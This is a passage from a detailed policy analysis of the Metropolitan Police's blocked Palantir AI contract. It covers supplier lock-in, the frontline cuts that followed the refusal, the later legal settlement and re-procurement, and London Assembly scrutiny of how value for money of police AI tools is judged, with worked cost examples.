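Even a short contract can lock a buyer into one supplier. The Met would have linked its records through Palantir's software, trained staff to use it and redesigned its working methods around it. It would also have lost the people who used to do the work by hand. To switch suppliers, it would have had to rebuild all of this while still running the police force.

MOPAC was worried that the Met could become too dependent on one supplier's technology, according to a Guardian report summarised in Police Professional's *London mayor blocks proposed MPS contract with Palantir* (2026). Jukes noted that the refusal letter didn't mention lock-in, and presumed that the Met had reassured MOPAC about it. That seems optimistic, because the Deputy Mayor had raised lock-in six days before refusing. The Independent reported that Comer-Schwartz raised a related problem in the letter,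 writing that extending the contract, which she described as a common request from the Met, would increase the risks.

The Met had taken some precautions that gave it a legal right to leave. The framework came with standard terms on ending a contract, and Jukes argued that committing to one year at a time would let the Met test the market again as more suppliers matured. It is less clear whether the Met could have afforded to leave, because 92% of the forecast net gain depended on taking the second year. After that second year, the Met would still have been waiting for its own data platform.

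If UOA had succeeded, the Met would have become more dependent on Palantir. If UOA really saved £48.2 million a year and nothing else could replace it, Palantir could have almost doubled its annual price of £24.8 million before the Met would have been better off without it. A credible rival would have prevented such a price rise, but the Met had just concluded that there wasn't one.

Jukes gave no estimate of what leaving Palantir would cost. The Met would have had to move its data, retrain staff and probably run two systems during the change. Six months of overlap at Palantir's second-year price would have cost £12.4 million, nearly half of the net gain the Met had forecast.

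## What the Met and MOPAC did after the refusal

After the refusal, the Met still had to cut 1,150 posts by March 2027, but without the software that was supposed to take over the work of about 500 of them. In his letter of 12 June, Jukes wrote that the Met would have to make those 500 cuts in frontline services instead of in its middle and back offices.

### The 500 posts

Rowley had reported the problem to MOPAC's London Policing Board the day before. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Palantir moves to sue Mayor of London over blocked Met AI contract* (2026), his report shows that 100 of the 500 posts were in Serious and Organised Crime. The Met had therefore planned to lose some serious crime staff even if it got UOA, and was relying on the software to make up for them.

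Rowley also gave higher figures. He spoke of up to 700 frontline posts in broadcast interviews. The BBC's *Deputy mayor questioned over blocked Palantir deal* reports that he spoke of up to 750 job cuts at the board meeting. Timing may explain some of the difference, since removing 750 posts for six months saves as much pay as removing 500 for nine. These were all forecasts from June and don't show how many posts the Met later cut.

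Local Government Lawyer put the Met's 2026-27 budget shortfall at £100 million, but Jukes's letter gave £30 million. The larger figure may be the shortfall before subtracting savings the Met had already planned.

The case that the refusal forced these cuts is weaker for 2026-27 than the Met suggested. The Met no longer had to pay £25.3 million for UOA's first year, and it had forecast that the contract would leave it only £2 million better off by the end of that year. The March budget implies a cost of £74,300 a post, so £25.3 million would pay for about 340 posts for a year. The Met may have been keeping the money for another supplier, but Jukes didn't say so. His argument is stronger for 2027-28, when the Met had expected UOA to save £23.4 million more than it cost.

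Rowley's report said the Met would also lower its operational targets for 2026-27 because it would be using less advanced technology than planned. If the Met buys a similar tool in 2027 and measures it against these lower targets, the tool will look better than it would have against the original ones.

### What the Police and Crime Committee asked for

The Police and Crime Committee questioned Comer-Schwartz on 17 June. Its Conservative chair, Susan Hall, asked whether Comer-Schwartz would apologise when Londoners faced more cuts. "I make no apologies for making sure that we have the right oversight," she replied. She told Gareth Roberts, a Liberal Democrat, that she had not seen the contingency list of possible cuts.

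The Met may have had little to disclose. Rowley had told the board that the Met hadn't developed a contingency list, because it had hoped to avoid the reductions. Hall (2026) nevertheless asked the Deputy Mayor for "the original contingency list" in her letter of 13 July, so the committee evidently believed that the Met had one.

The letter also records that Comer-Schwartz asked the Met, both before and after she refused the purchase, for a breakdown of the operational and financial effects of stopping it. By the hearing she knew only the headline areas. She had therefore refused UOA without knowing in any detail what the Met would cut instead, and the Met had not worked that out when it asked for £50 million.

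This was a serious gap in the appraisal. The Met had compared UOA with carrying on as before, which wasn't possible because 1,150 posts had to go in any case. Comparing UOA with a particular set of frontline cuts would have been more useful, and might well have helped the Met. If the alternative to UOA was closing a unit that prevented serious violence, for example, the software could have been worth more to London than the £75.5 million forecast.

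Hall asked for the information needed to make that comparison, including:

- the full list of areas the Met was considering for cuts
- the questions that Comer-Schwartz and Khan had put to the Met, and the data they were still waiting for
- any savings assumptions and redeployment plans that the Met had yet to confirm
- how and when the Met would settle the final cuts
- what thought the Met and MOPAC had given to the risk of a legal challenge to UOA's work.

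Hall set a deadline of 7 August. The Met had planned to present detailed options within two weeks of the hearing, and she was writing almost four weeks after the hearing.

### Palantir's High Court claim

In early June, Palantir's lawyers sent MOPAC a pre-action letter, the formal warning that comes before a court challenge. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in the UK, accused the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, of "putting politics over public safety". The company began its High Court claim later that month, according to *Sadiq Khan Backtracks on Blocking Palantir From Met Contract* (Sheera, 2026). By September, The Jewish Chronicle had reported that Khan's messages would be searched in connection with the dispute (*Sadiq Khan’s texts and emails to be searched*, 2026).

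Under the settlement of 14 October, both sides withdrew their allegations. Palantir didn't get the £50 million contract, but the two sides jointly stated that MOPAC had never had a policy against contracting with the company and that it was welcome to bid again. The settlement may have given Palantir much of what it wanted, since Koopman reported that it had sued partly to protect itself from discrimination in future contracts and to repair its reputation.

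Prinsley put the cost to the taxpayer at up to £3.3 million, without naming a source or giving a breakdown. That would be about 1.7 times the price of running the workforce-data pilot for a year. Approving the contract might also have led to a court case, since a rival supplier could have challenged a £50 million award made without a competition.

### The new purchase

Jukes wanted the new purchase of UOA to take no more than three months. Four months after his letter, the Met evidently hadn't completed it, because the October settlement left Palantir free to compete for the work in a new procurement. Police Professional had reported in June that the process would take place over the coming year.

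MOPAC required the new competition to be open to a wide range of suppliers. Khan's spokesperson told Sheera that the competition would choose a long-term provider of "this capability", and that the Met could extend the pilot in the meantime. "This capability" could mean a permanent version of the workforce tool or the much larger UOA platform, which would have included that tool.

If it meant UOA, any assessment of MOPAC's decision should include the cost of the delay. Suppose the Met started an identical contract in April 2027 and achieved all the savings it had forecast. By March 2028 it would be £2 million better off, compared with £25.4 million if it had started a year earlier. The larger gains would come a year late and wouldn't help with the 2027-28 budget gap. In return, the Met could compare prices and choose from a market that Jukes himself expected to improve. Nobody can tell whether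 the delay is worthwhile until the bids arrive, but it is much easier to justify if the original forecast was too optimistic.

Politicians were also pressing public bodies to consider suppliers other than Palantir. On 10 September the Assembly agreed a motion urging Khan to support British alternatives to large overseas technology suppliers (London Assembly, *After Palantir, Assembly calls for greater investment in British businesses*, 2026). The motion doesn't bind him. In June, MPs on the House of Commons science and technology committee had called Palantir the most worrying example of the public sector's reliance on a few technology firms. Ministers were reviewing the company's £330 million NHS contract and deciding whether to use a break clause in 2027, according to Local Government Lawyer. NHS England was one of the customers that had recommended Palantir to the Met, so the review's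 outcome would be useful evidence for the new competition.

### The continuing pilot

Within about two weeks, MOPAC granted the Met's other request, to extend the workforce-data pilot by 12 months, at a cost of just under £2 million. The procurement site Mercell dates the award notice to 20 July and lists MOPAC as the buyer.

This is almost certainly the pilot that Mosley described to the Police and Crime Committee on 2 December. According to *Low public trust in Met police AI* (Jaffer, 2026), he said it focused on "integrity problems within the Met". Palantir seems never to have left the Met, although the article's headline describes it as returning.

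MOPAC presented the extension as a way to keep an existing capability during the competition, but Assistant Commissioner Rachel Williams said the Met would also explore wider uses of the technology, to streamline administration and improve efficiency. Those uses are closer to UOA than to catching corrupt officers. If the Met tries them during the pilot and first records how long each task takes without the software, it could finally measure how many staff hours the software saves.

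A longer pilot also gives Palantir an advantage. If the new contract started in late July, Palantir will have spent almost 18 months working in the Met's systems by the time the contract ends. Its engineers will know the data, and Met staff will know its software. A rival would have to include the cost of learning the data and training Met staff, so its bid could be higher even if its product were just as good. MOPAC could make the competition fairer by giving every bidder the same description of the data and by counting the cost of moving away from Palantir separately from the bid price.

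The argument over Palantir's values also continued after the settlement. At the December hearing, the Green Assembly member Benali Hamdache asked how a political manifesto by the company's chief executive, Alex Karp, might affect its tools and public trust in them. Mosley replied that the manifesto did not materially affect how the company designed its software.

### The rules on who approves what

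Jukes also wanted to change the scheme of delegation. He proposed that the Met and MOPAC jointly appoint an independent reviewer, who would finish by the end of September. He wrote that the two bodies had been discussing a review for three years and that the £500,000 threshold was "holding back our reform". In his report to the board, Rowley accepted that they needed to reset how they oversee purchasing.

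Jukes pointed out that £500,000 is only 0.0125% of the Met's budget, which is correct for a budget of £4 billion. This is a fair argument about workload, because the Deputy Mayor has to approve many purchases that are tiny for the Met. But a contract's share of the budget is a poor guide to its risk. For example, the first Palantir pilot cost less than £500,000 and searched the records of the whole workforce.

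A higher threshold wouldn't have prevented the dispute over UOA, which cost far more than any limit a reviewer is likely to suggest. It would have had more effect on pilots. With a £2 million limit, the Met could have approved the 12-month extension itself, unless somebody classed it as novel or contentious. A reviewer could raise the limit for routine purchases such as vehicles and keep it low for software used to assess people.

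Another of Jukes's suggestions might do more to improve value for money. He and Comer-Schwartz had agreed to go through the Met's long list of planned technology purchases together and pick out those MOPAC wanted to examine. MOPAC could then ask about alternatives and baselines before the Met had chosen a supplier, whereas with UOA it sent most of its questions afterwards.

### PoliceAI and shared testing

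In June 2026, the same month as the committee's hearing, the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre that coordinates police use of AI in England and Wales. The Home Office is giving it £75 million over three years. According to Jaffer, it manages the testing and rollout of AI tools for frontline policing and criminal investigation.

The funding comes to £25 million a year, slightly less than the Met planned to pay Palantir for UOA's first year. Split equally, that is about £580,000 for each of the 43 forces. PoliceAI could still save a lot of money if it tests a tool once so that each force doesn't have to. It could also give MOPAC evidence from somebody other than the supplier or its existing customers.

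How much London could rely on that evidence depends on the question:

| Question about a tool | Could a national test answer it? | What the Met would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it make mistakes? | Mostly | Whether its own records are as clean as the test data |
| Does it work equally well for different groups? | Mostly, if the sample is large enough | Whether the sample resembles London's population |
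| How many minutes does it save on a task? | Partly | How long its own staff take now |
| How many hours would it save in a year? | No | How often its staff do the task |
| Would spending fall? | No | Which posts, overtime or old software it would cut |

Suppose a national test found that a redaction tool cut a job from 60 minutes to 20. A force that still did the work by hand would save 40 minutes each time. If the Met already had software that did the job in 30 minutes, it would save only 10, which might not cover the cost of the licence.

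The National Physical Laboratory's work on facial recognition is a precedent for this division of labour. The laboratory measured accuracy, but the Met still needed to know how many hours its officers had worked in Croydon to calculate the cost of an arrest there.

PoliceAI's funding is also temporary. If it ended early, as the previous government's £234 million for police productivity did, forces would have to pay for their own testing again or do without it. The Met would therefore be unwise to give up its ability to evaluate tools.

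### What a transparency record would show

Anna Cardoso, of the civil liberties group Liberty, told the December hearing that freedom of information requests weren't producing enough information about how the police use AI. She said all 43 forces had signed up to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2023, but very few were using it.

The standard is a government template for describing an algorithmic tool to the public. A full record explains who supplies the tool, what it is for, how staff did the work before, what alternatives the organisation considered, how often staff use the tool and how well it performs. A value-for-money appraisal also needs several of these details, but a reader would usually have to look up the price in the contract notice.

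A record would therefore be more useful for some tools than for others. The price of the workforce-data pilot is already public, but its performance is not. A good record could show how the Met looked for misconduct before, whether it considered a cheaper method, and how many of the software's flags turned out to be right. A record would add much less for live facial recognition, where the Met already publishes alerts and arrests but not costs.

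The Met could reasonably leave out details that would help a corrupt officer avoid detection but still publish totals, such as the number of flags, the number that investigators confirmed and the hours they spent checking. MOPAC wouldn't need a new law to get these records. It could make publishing them a condition of approving a contract, and the extra work ought to be small because most of the content should already be in the business case.

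Better records might also affect public support for police AI. The Police Foundation, a think tank, found in June that about 80% of Londoners supported the police adopting new technology, but when it asked about AI in general, 40% opposed police use and 33% supported it. Cardoso thought that trust in police AI depended on trust in the police themselves, which would limit how much publishing records could help.

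### The costs of depending on AI

Marina Ahmad, a Labour Assembly member, published a report in late November on the risks to the Met of depending on AI. The risks included "de-skilling", in which staff lose the ability to do work that software does for them, and greater vulnerability to cyberattack. A savings forecast can easily miss both, because they aren't part of the contract price and appear only after staff have come to rely on a tool.

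De-skilling affects quality as well as cost. An analyst who has read thousands of intelligence reports can often spot when a computer's ranking is wrong. If the Met stopped training people to do such searches by hand, it would gradually lose the staff best able to check the software.

The Met could guard against this by keeping a small group of staff who still do the work manually. If it had bought UOA and kept 20 of the 500 posts for this, they would have cost about £1.5 million a year at £74,300 each. That is nearly three-quarters of the £2 million net gain the Met forecast for the first year.

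The case for paying for such a reserve depends partly on how often the software fails. If UOA had been doing the work of 500 people and a cyberattack had shut it down for five working days, the Met would have lost about £840,000 worth of work. Counting only staff time, a reserve of 20 people would cost as much each year as an outage of about nine working days, even though 20 people couldn't do the work of 500. A better reason to keep them is that they could handle the most urgent cases during an outage, when a delayed search might leave somebody in danger.

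Checking AI's output also takes time. Earlier in 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police apologised to MPs for giving them incorrect evidence about a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv football fans. He said the error came from using Microsoft Copilot, which had generated a fictitious example that the force used. The Met also uses Copilot, for general office work. If someone saves 20 minutes on a document but spends five checking it, checking takes up a quarter of the time saved. Skipping the check would make the saving look larger, but errors could go unnoticed.

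## The committee's questions, from the June hearing to the November letter

The Budget and Performance Committee questioned MOPAC and the Met about police technology on 1 June 2026, five months before its November letter and 11 days after MOPAC refused UOA. The questions were part of a wider inquiry into why London had fewer officers.

### The June hearing

The committee wanted to know why officer numbers had fallen while the Met's funding was growing faster than inflation. Its count combined police officers with community support officers, who patrol in uniform but have fewer powers. Jaffer (2026), in *Met Police officer numbers continuing to stagnate due to “decade of underfunding”*, gave separate figures for the two groups and for other civilian staff:

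| | April 2023 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 34,523 | 31,181 | Down 3,342 (9.7%) |
| Community support officers | 1,208 | 1,389 | Up 181 (15.0%) |
| Both groups, as the committee counted them | 35,731 | 32,570 | Down 3,161 (8.8%) |
| Other civilian staff | 10,359 | 11,558 | Up 1,199 (11.6%) |
| Whole workforce | 46,090 | 44,128 | Down 1,962 (4.3%) |

The fall looks steep partly because it is measured from April 2023, when officer numbers were at a peak after the national recruitment drive ended the month before. The Met had only about 400 fewer officers than in 2016, when Khan became Mayor.

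The Met's civilian staff had grown by almost 1,200 in the previous three years. Some of the new staff may have taken over office work from officers, which would be a sensible use of money. But because of this growth, if the Met later reports that software has shrunk its back office, it will need to give a starting date for the comparison.

Comer-Schwartz blamed a decade of underfunding. She told the committee that the Met's funding had risen by only 2% in cash between 2010 and 2025, a cut of 34% after inflation. That could explain why the force is smaller than it would like, but it explains a fall since 2023 less convincingly, because funding rose in real terms in both 2024-25 and 2025-26. She also pointed to rising wages, equipment costs and borrowing costs, which seem a better explanation if they rose faster than general prices.

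Pay has by far the largest effect on the Met's budget. The workforce accounts for about 80% of spending, according to a machine-written summary of the hearing by Open Council Network (2026). On a £4 billion budget, a pay rise one percentage point above forecast would cost about £32 million, more than MOPAC had set aside for innovative technology in 2026-27.

The Met used to draw on its reserves in bad years. Amana Humayun, MOPAC's chief finance officer, told the committee that these were now extremely limited. Dan Worsley, then the Met's finance chief, had told it in December 2025 that they were at 2% and could go no lower. If he meant 2% of a £4 billion budget, the reserves were about £80 million, well below the £125 million gap that MOPAC forecast for 2027-28 if the Met missed its savings. With reserves that low, the Met can't easily absorb a technology purchase that goes wrong, and if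 the savings come late, it has to cut something else in the same year.

Adrian Wight, the Met's interim finance chief, said the force had to recruit 2,000 officers a year to keep its numbers level, because about 7% of its officers leave annually. The Met could therefore save money from the time AI frees up, without making anyone redundant, by leaving posts empty. At that rate, about 180 posts would become vacant each month. But Khan had promised to put 1,300 more officers, community support officers and volunteer special constables on the streets by 2028. That pledge would make it hard for the Met to use AI as a reason to recruit fewer officers.

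In a written answer to Garratt the week before the hearing, Khan said he expected officer numbers to stay at around 31,250 this year. He added that the Met might have to look at cutting its workforce if extra funding and technology didn't provide enough. MOPAC had refused the Met's biggest technology purchase days earlier.

That refusal took up a large part of the hearing. According to Open Council Network, Comer-Schwartz said she had turned UOA down purely because of the process. Wight said he was not clear exactly what had gone wrong. Either MOPAC had not explained to the Met's finance chief what evidence it would accept, or the Met did not accept the explanation. Either way, the Met could easily make the same mistake with its next purchase.

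Three outside experts then gave evidence, and two described problems that software might not solve. Tom Kirchmaier of the London School of Economics saw "huge potential" in deploying officers at the right time and in the right place. Blair Gibbs, director of the Police Foundation, said neighbourhood officers in a Home Office survey spent 18% of their time on patrol, although the survey didn't cover the Met. He also cited Metropolitan Police Federation data showing about 215,000 cancelled rest days, or roughly seven per officer, and said protests in central London were a cause.

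If an AI tool saved each neighbourhood officer 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and officers spent all of it on patrol, the share of their time on patrol would rise from 18% to about 22%. They would gain no patrol time on days when the Met sent them to a protest. Better rostering might achieve as much for less money, so an appraisal of the tool should include it as an option.

### The July letter

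The committee authorised Garratt, a Conservative, to agree its response to the hearing after consulting the other parties' lead members. The covering form shows that he consulted Labour's Krupesh Hirani, the Green Party's Zack Polanski and the Liberal Democrat Gareth Roberts, and approved the letter on 3 July. He sent it to Khan four days later.

In its public summary, the London Assembly's *Letter to the Mayor on police funding and officer numbers* (2026), the committee suggested that innovation and investment could ease the Met's tough choices, and called on Khan to press ministers to restore the productivity funding that the Treasury had withdrawn. Garratt was more cautious in the letter itself, reporting the experts' warning against treating technology as a straightforward substitute for staff, partly because alerts create work for officers.

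He was also concerned that technology costs might rise faster than wages, and that relying on a single provider could make the problem worse because that provider could raise its prices. The committee wanted to understand how the Met weighed these risks and how any long-term plan for policing fed into its technology planning. The letter doesn't mention Palantir or UOA, although members had spent much of the hearing on them.

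Garratt's evidence on prices was thin. He cited a March 2025 article by the Institute of Government and Public Policy about IT costs across the public sector, and gave no figures from the Met's own contracts. But the concern is reasonable, because a tool that saves money when the Met buys it can stop doing so later. In a hypothetical case where software costing £1 million a year replaces posts costing £1.2 million, and the supplier raises its price by 8% a year while wages rise by 3%, the software would cost more than the posts after four annual increases.

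| Year | Software | Pay for the posts removed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000,000 | £1,200,000 | £200,000 |
| 2 | £1,080,000 | £1,236,000 | £156,000 |
| 3 | £1,166,000 | £1,273,000 | £107,000 |
| 4 | £1,260,000 | £1,311,000 | £52,000 |
| 5 | £1,360,000 | £1,351,000 | £10,000 loss |

The software still saves about £500,000 over the five years, but by the fifth it costs more than the staff would have, and the Met would have to recruit and train new people to go back to using staff. If wages rose faster than the software's price, the saving would grow. New suppliers might well push prices down. The Met could reduce the risk by agreeing a limit on price rises before it removed any posts.

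Garratt asked Khan to respond by 4 September, which gave him just over eight weeks. No published reply had been found by early December, though Khan may have sent one. In January 2026 Garratt told the Assembly that Khan had not answered Garratt's letter of 7 November 2025. Khan corrected him in a letter on the London Assembly website, saying he had replied on 23 January, six days before Garratt spoke. That reply took 11 weeks. At the same pace, a reply to the July letter would have arrived on 22 September.

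Garratt put his question about the Met's planning to Khan, so even a prompt reply to the committee would have required Khan's office to get the answer from the Met first.

### The October session on benchmarking

The committee returned to policing on 20 October. According to the London Assembly's *The Mayor's Budget* (2026), the committee planned to ask policing, transport and financial experts how to benchmark policing and how Transport for London should manage its budget as travel habits changed. The Open Government Network's *Budget and Performance Committee* lists the difficulty of benchmarking crime internationally among the main subjects discussed.

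Benchmarking means comparing a force with others or with a common standard. One such comparison has already shaped the argument over police numbers. MOPAC's 2025-26 budget gave the Met's assessment that it needed 38,000 officers and 19,000 staff, given London's population and the size of police forces in other capitals. According to the London Assembly's *Letter to the Mayor* (2025), the committee noticed that this ambition was missing from the following year's draft. Humayun explained that a budget "is not a statement of ambition". In June, Comer-Schwartz confirmed that the goal of 38,000 officers still stood.

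It isn't clear what the goal covers. Khan described it as a number of officers, which would leave the Met 6,819 short. Open Council Network reported that Comer-Schwartz said it included community support officers, which would make the gap 5,430.

Technology could in principle make up for some of the missing officers, but it would have to save a lot of time. An officer works 1,768 hours a year, so 6,819 officers would work about 12 million hours. To free that much time, the Met would have to save each of its existing officers about an hour and three-quarters every shift, more than five times the 20 minutes in the patrol example.

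A benchmark that counts only officers wouldn't show a gain in productivity. If AI made every officer 10% more productive, the Met would still be 6,819 officers short of its goal. A more useful test of a tool would compare how long different forces take to do the same task, such as preparing a burglary file, with and without the software.

### The November letter

The London Assembly last updated its notice of the committee's AI letter on 19 November 2026. The notice has one sentence on the letter's subject, which is how MOPAC judges whether AI tools give value for money. A search in early December did not find the letter, its covering form or any reply, so the letter's exact date, signatory, addressee, evidence, recommendations and deadline remain unknown.

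That sentence shows that the committee was asking about MOPAC's method of evaluation, but leaves unclear whether the tools belong to MOPAC or the Met. MOPAC's own staff may use AI for office work, but MOPAC also evaluates the Met's larger purchases before approving them.

The picture of facial recognition on the notice is probably a stock image rather than a sign that the letter is about cameras. The London Assembly also used it on 1 December to announce the Police and Crime Committee's hearing on AI.

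The July letter is therefore the best public record of what the committee wanted to know about police technology. In it, the committee raised concerns about follow-up work, rising prices, dependence on one supplier and long-term planning. It may have repeated these concerns in November or raised others.

### The timing and the 2027-28 budget

The committee was starting its annual examination of the Mayor's budget when the notice appeared. It would begin with the draft GLA:Mayor budget, according to the London Assembly's *How will the Mayor’s budget deliver for London?* (2026), last updated on 16 November. That budget covers the Mayor's own organisation at City Hall and is separate from MOPAC's. By 1 December the committee had also written to Khan about the GLA:Mayor budget, in the London Assembly's *Letter to the Mayor on 2027-28 GLA:Mayor Budget* (2026).

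Nothing in the notice of the AI letter connects it to the budget. But the committee had written to Khan at a similar point in 2025. In the London Assembly's *Pre-budget letter 2026-27* (2025), it called on him to use the coming budget to address the Met's long-term finances. The remaining stages of that budget were:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| The committee questioned MOPAC and the Met on the draft police budget | 10 December 2025 |
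| The committee wrote to Khan about it | 22 December 2025 |
| Khan published his first combined draft | 15 January 2026 |
| The Assembly debated the draft and could amend it by a simple majority | 29 January 2026 |
| Khan published the final draft | 18 February 2026 |
| The Assembly held its final vote, with two-thirds needed for an amendment | 26 February 2026 |

If the 2027-28 budget follows a similar timetable, the speed of MOPAC's answer will matter. If MOPAC took as long as the July letter allowed, counting from 19 November, its answer would arrive in mid-January, in time for the Assembly's first budget debate. If it took 11 weeks, as Khan's reply did the previous winter, the answer would arrive on 4 February, when the Assembly would probably have lost its chance to amend the budget by a simple majority.

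A late answer could still be useful. According to the London Assembly, Khan planned to consider any committee comments that arrived too late for his first draft of the 2026-27 budget when he prepared the final one. If the committee again questions MOPAC about the police budget in December, members can also ask, without waiting for a written answer, which AI savings the draft relies on and what evidence supports them.

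They should treat the size of the 2027-28 gap with some caution. In Khan's 2025-26 budget, the Met expected to need £159 million of savings in 2026-27 that it had not yet identified. By December 2025 that figure had fallen to £20 million, according to the London Assembly, partly because of expected extra funding and "managing the balance sheet". The £125 million forecast for 2027-28 could shrink for similar reasons. If it does, MOPAC shouldn't credit AI unless it can trace part of the improvement to particular tools.

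### What a full answer would contain

MOPAC would first have to list the tools it was writing about, with their prices and the people who approved them. If the list covered only MOPAC's own office software, the sums would probably be small and MOPAC would already hold the records. If it covered the Met's tools, it would need to include purchases below £500,000, such as the first Palantir pilot, which cost £489,999.

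MOPAC would also have to explain what it means by evaluating value for money. Comer-Schwartz's evidence in June suggests that MOPAC relies heavily on process, so that if the Met sets out its needs fairly and several suppliers compete, it can be reasonably confident about the price. Competition is good evidence that the Met isn't overpaying, but much weaker evidence that the tool will save time, because even a perfectly run competition could result in software that staff hardly use. MOPAC would therefore also need evidence of results and a date for checking them.

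London's boroughs have struggled with the same problem. The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) helps them with digital projects, and its *Baselining, the key to unlocking value in local government using AI* found that boroughs were not measuring efficiencies from new technology. Technology teams often discovered unexpected benefits afterwards and used them to justify the purchase, but without a baseline nobody could tell how large those benefits were. A careful answer from MOPAC would separate the benefits the Met forecast before buying a tool from those it noticed later.

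MOPAC would then need to show its calculation for each tool. The table gives an example for transcription of witness statements, one of the uses in MOPAC's draft budget for 2026-27. It compares a typical headline claim with a fuller account, using invented figures for a tool that handles 100,000 statements a year. The £30 hourly cost of a constable comes from the Policing Productivity Review.

| | Headline claim | Fuller account |
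|---|---|---|
| Time per statement without the tool | 60 minutes, measured the year before | 57 minutes, measured over the same months in teams without it |
| Time per statement with the tool | 35 minutes | 45 minutes, including 10 for checking |
| Time saved each year | 41,667 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Value at £30 an hour | £1.25 million | £600,000 |
| Licence | £450,000 | £450,000 |
| Net value | £800,000 | £150,000 |
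| Overtime no longer needed | Not stated | £150,000 |
| Effect on spending | Not stated | £300,000 more |

The tool is worth buying on both calculations, but its net value is more than 80% lower on the fuller one. The fuller calculation also shows that the tool would widen the budget gap, because the Met would pay £450,000 for the licence and save only £150,000 in overtime.

To address the concerns from July, MOPAC would have to extend the calculation over several years. It would need to show how much the supplier could raise its price before the tool stopped paying for itself, and what switching suppliers would cost the Met. In the transcription example, a price rise of a third would reduce the net value to zero. MOPAC should also state in advance what result would lead it to end a contract. Otherwise a disappointing first year can become an argument for giving the tool more time.

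MOPAC has probably done some of this work already. In July, Hall, who also sits on the Budget and Performance Committee, asked Comer-Schwartz for the Met's unconfirmed savings assumptions. In April, MOPAC sent the Met 49 questions about UOA, which are probably the most detailed record of how MOPAC tests a large AI purchase. MOPAC could publish the questions, with any commercial secrets removed, and note which answers it found inadequate. The Met and its suppliers would then know what evidence to collect before the next purchase.
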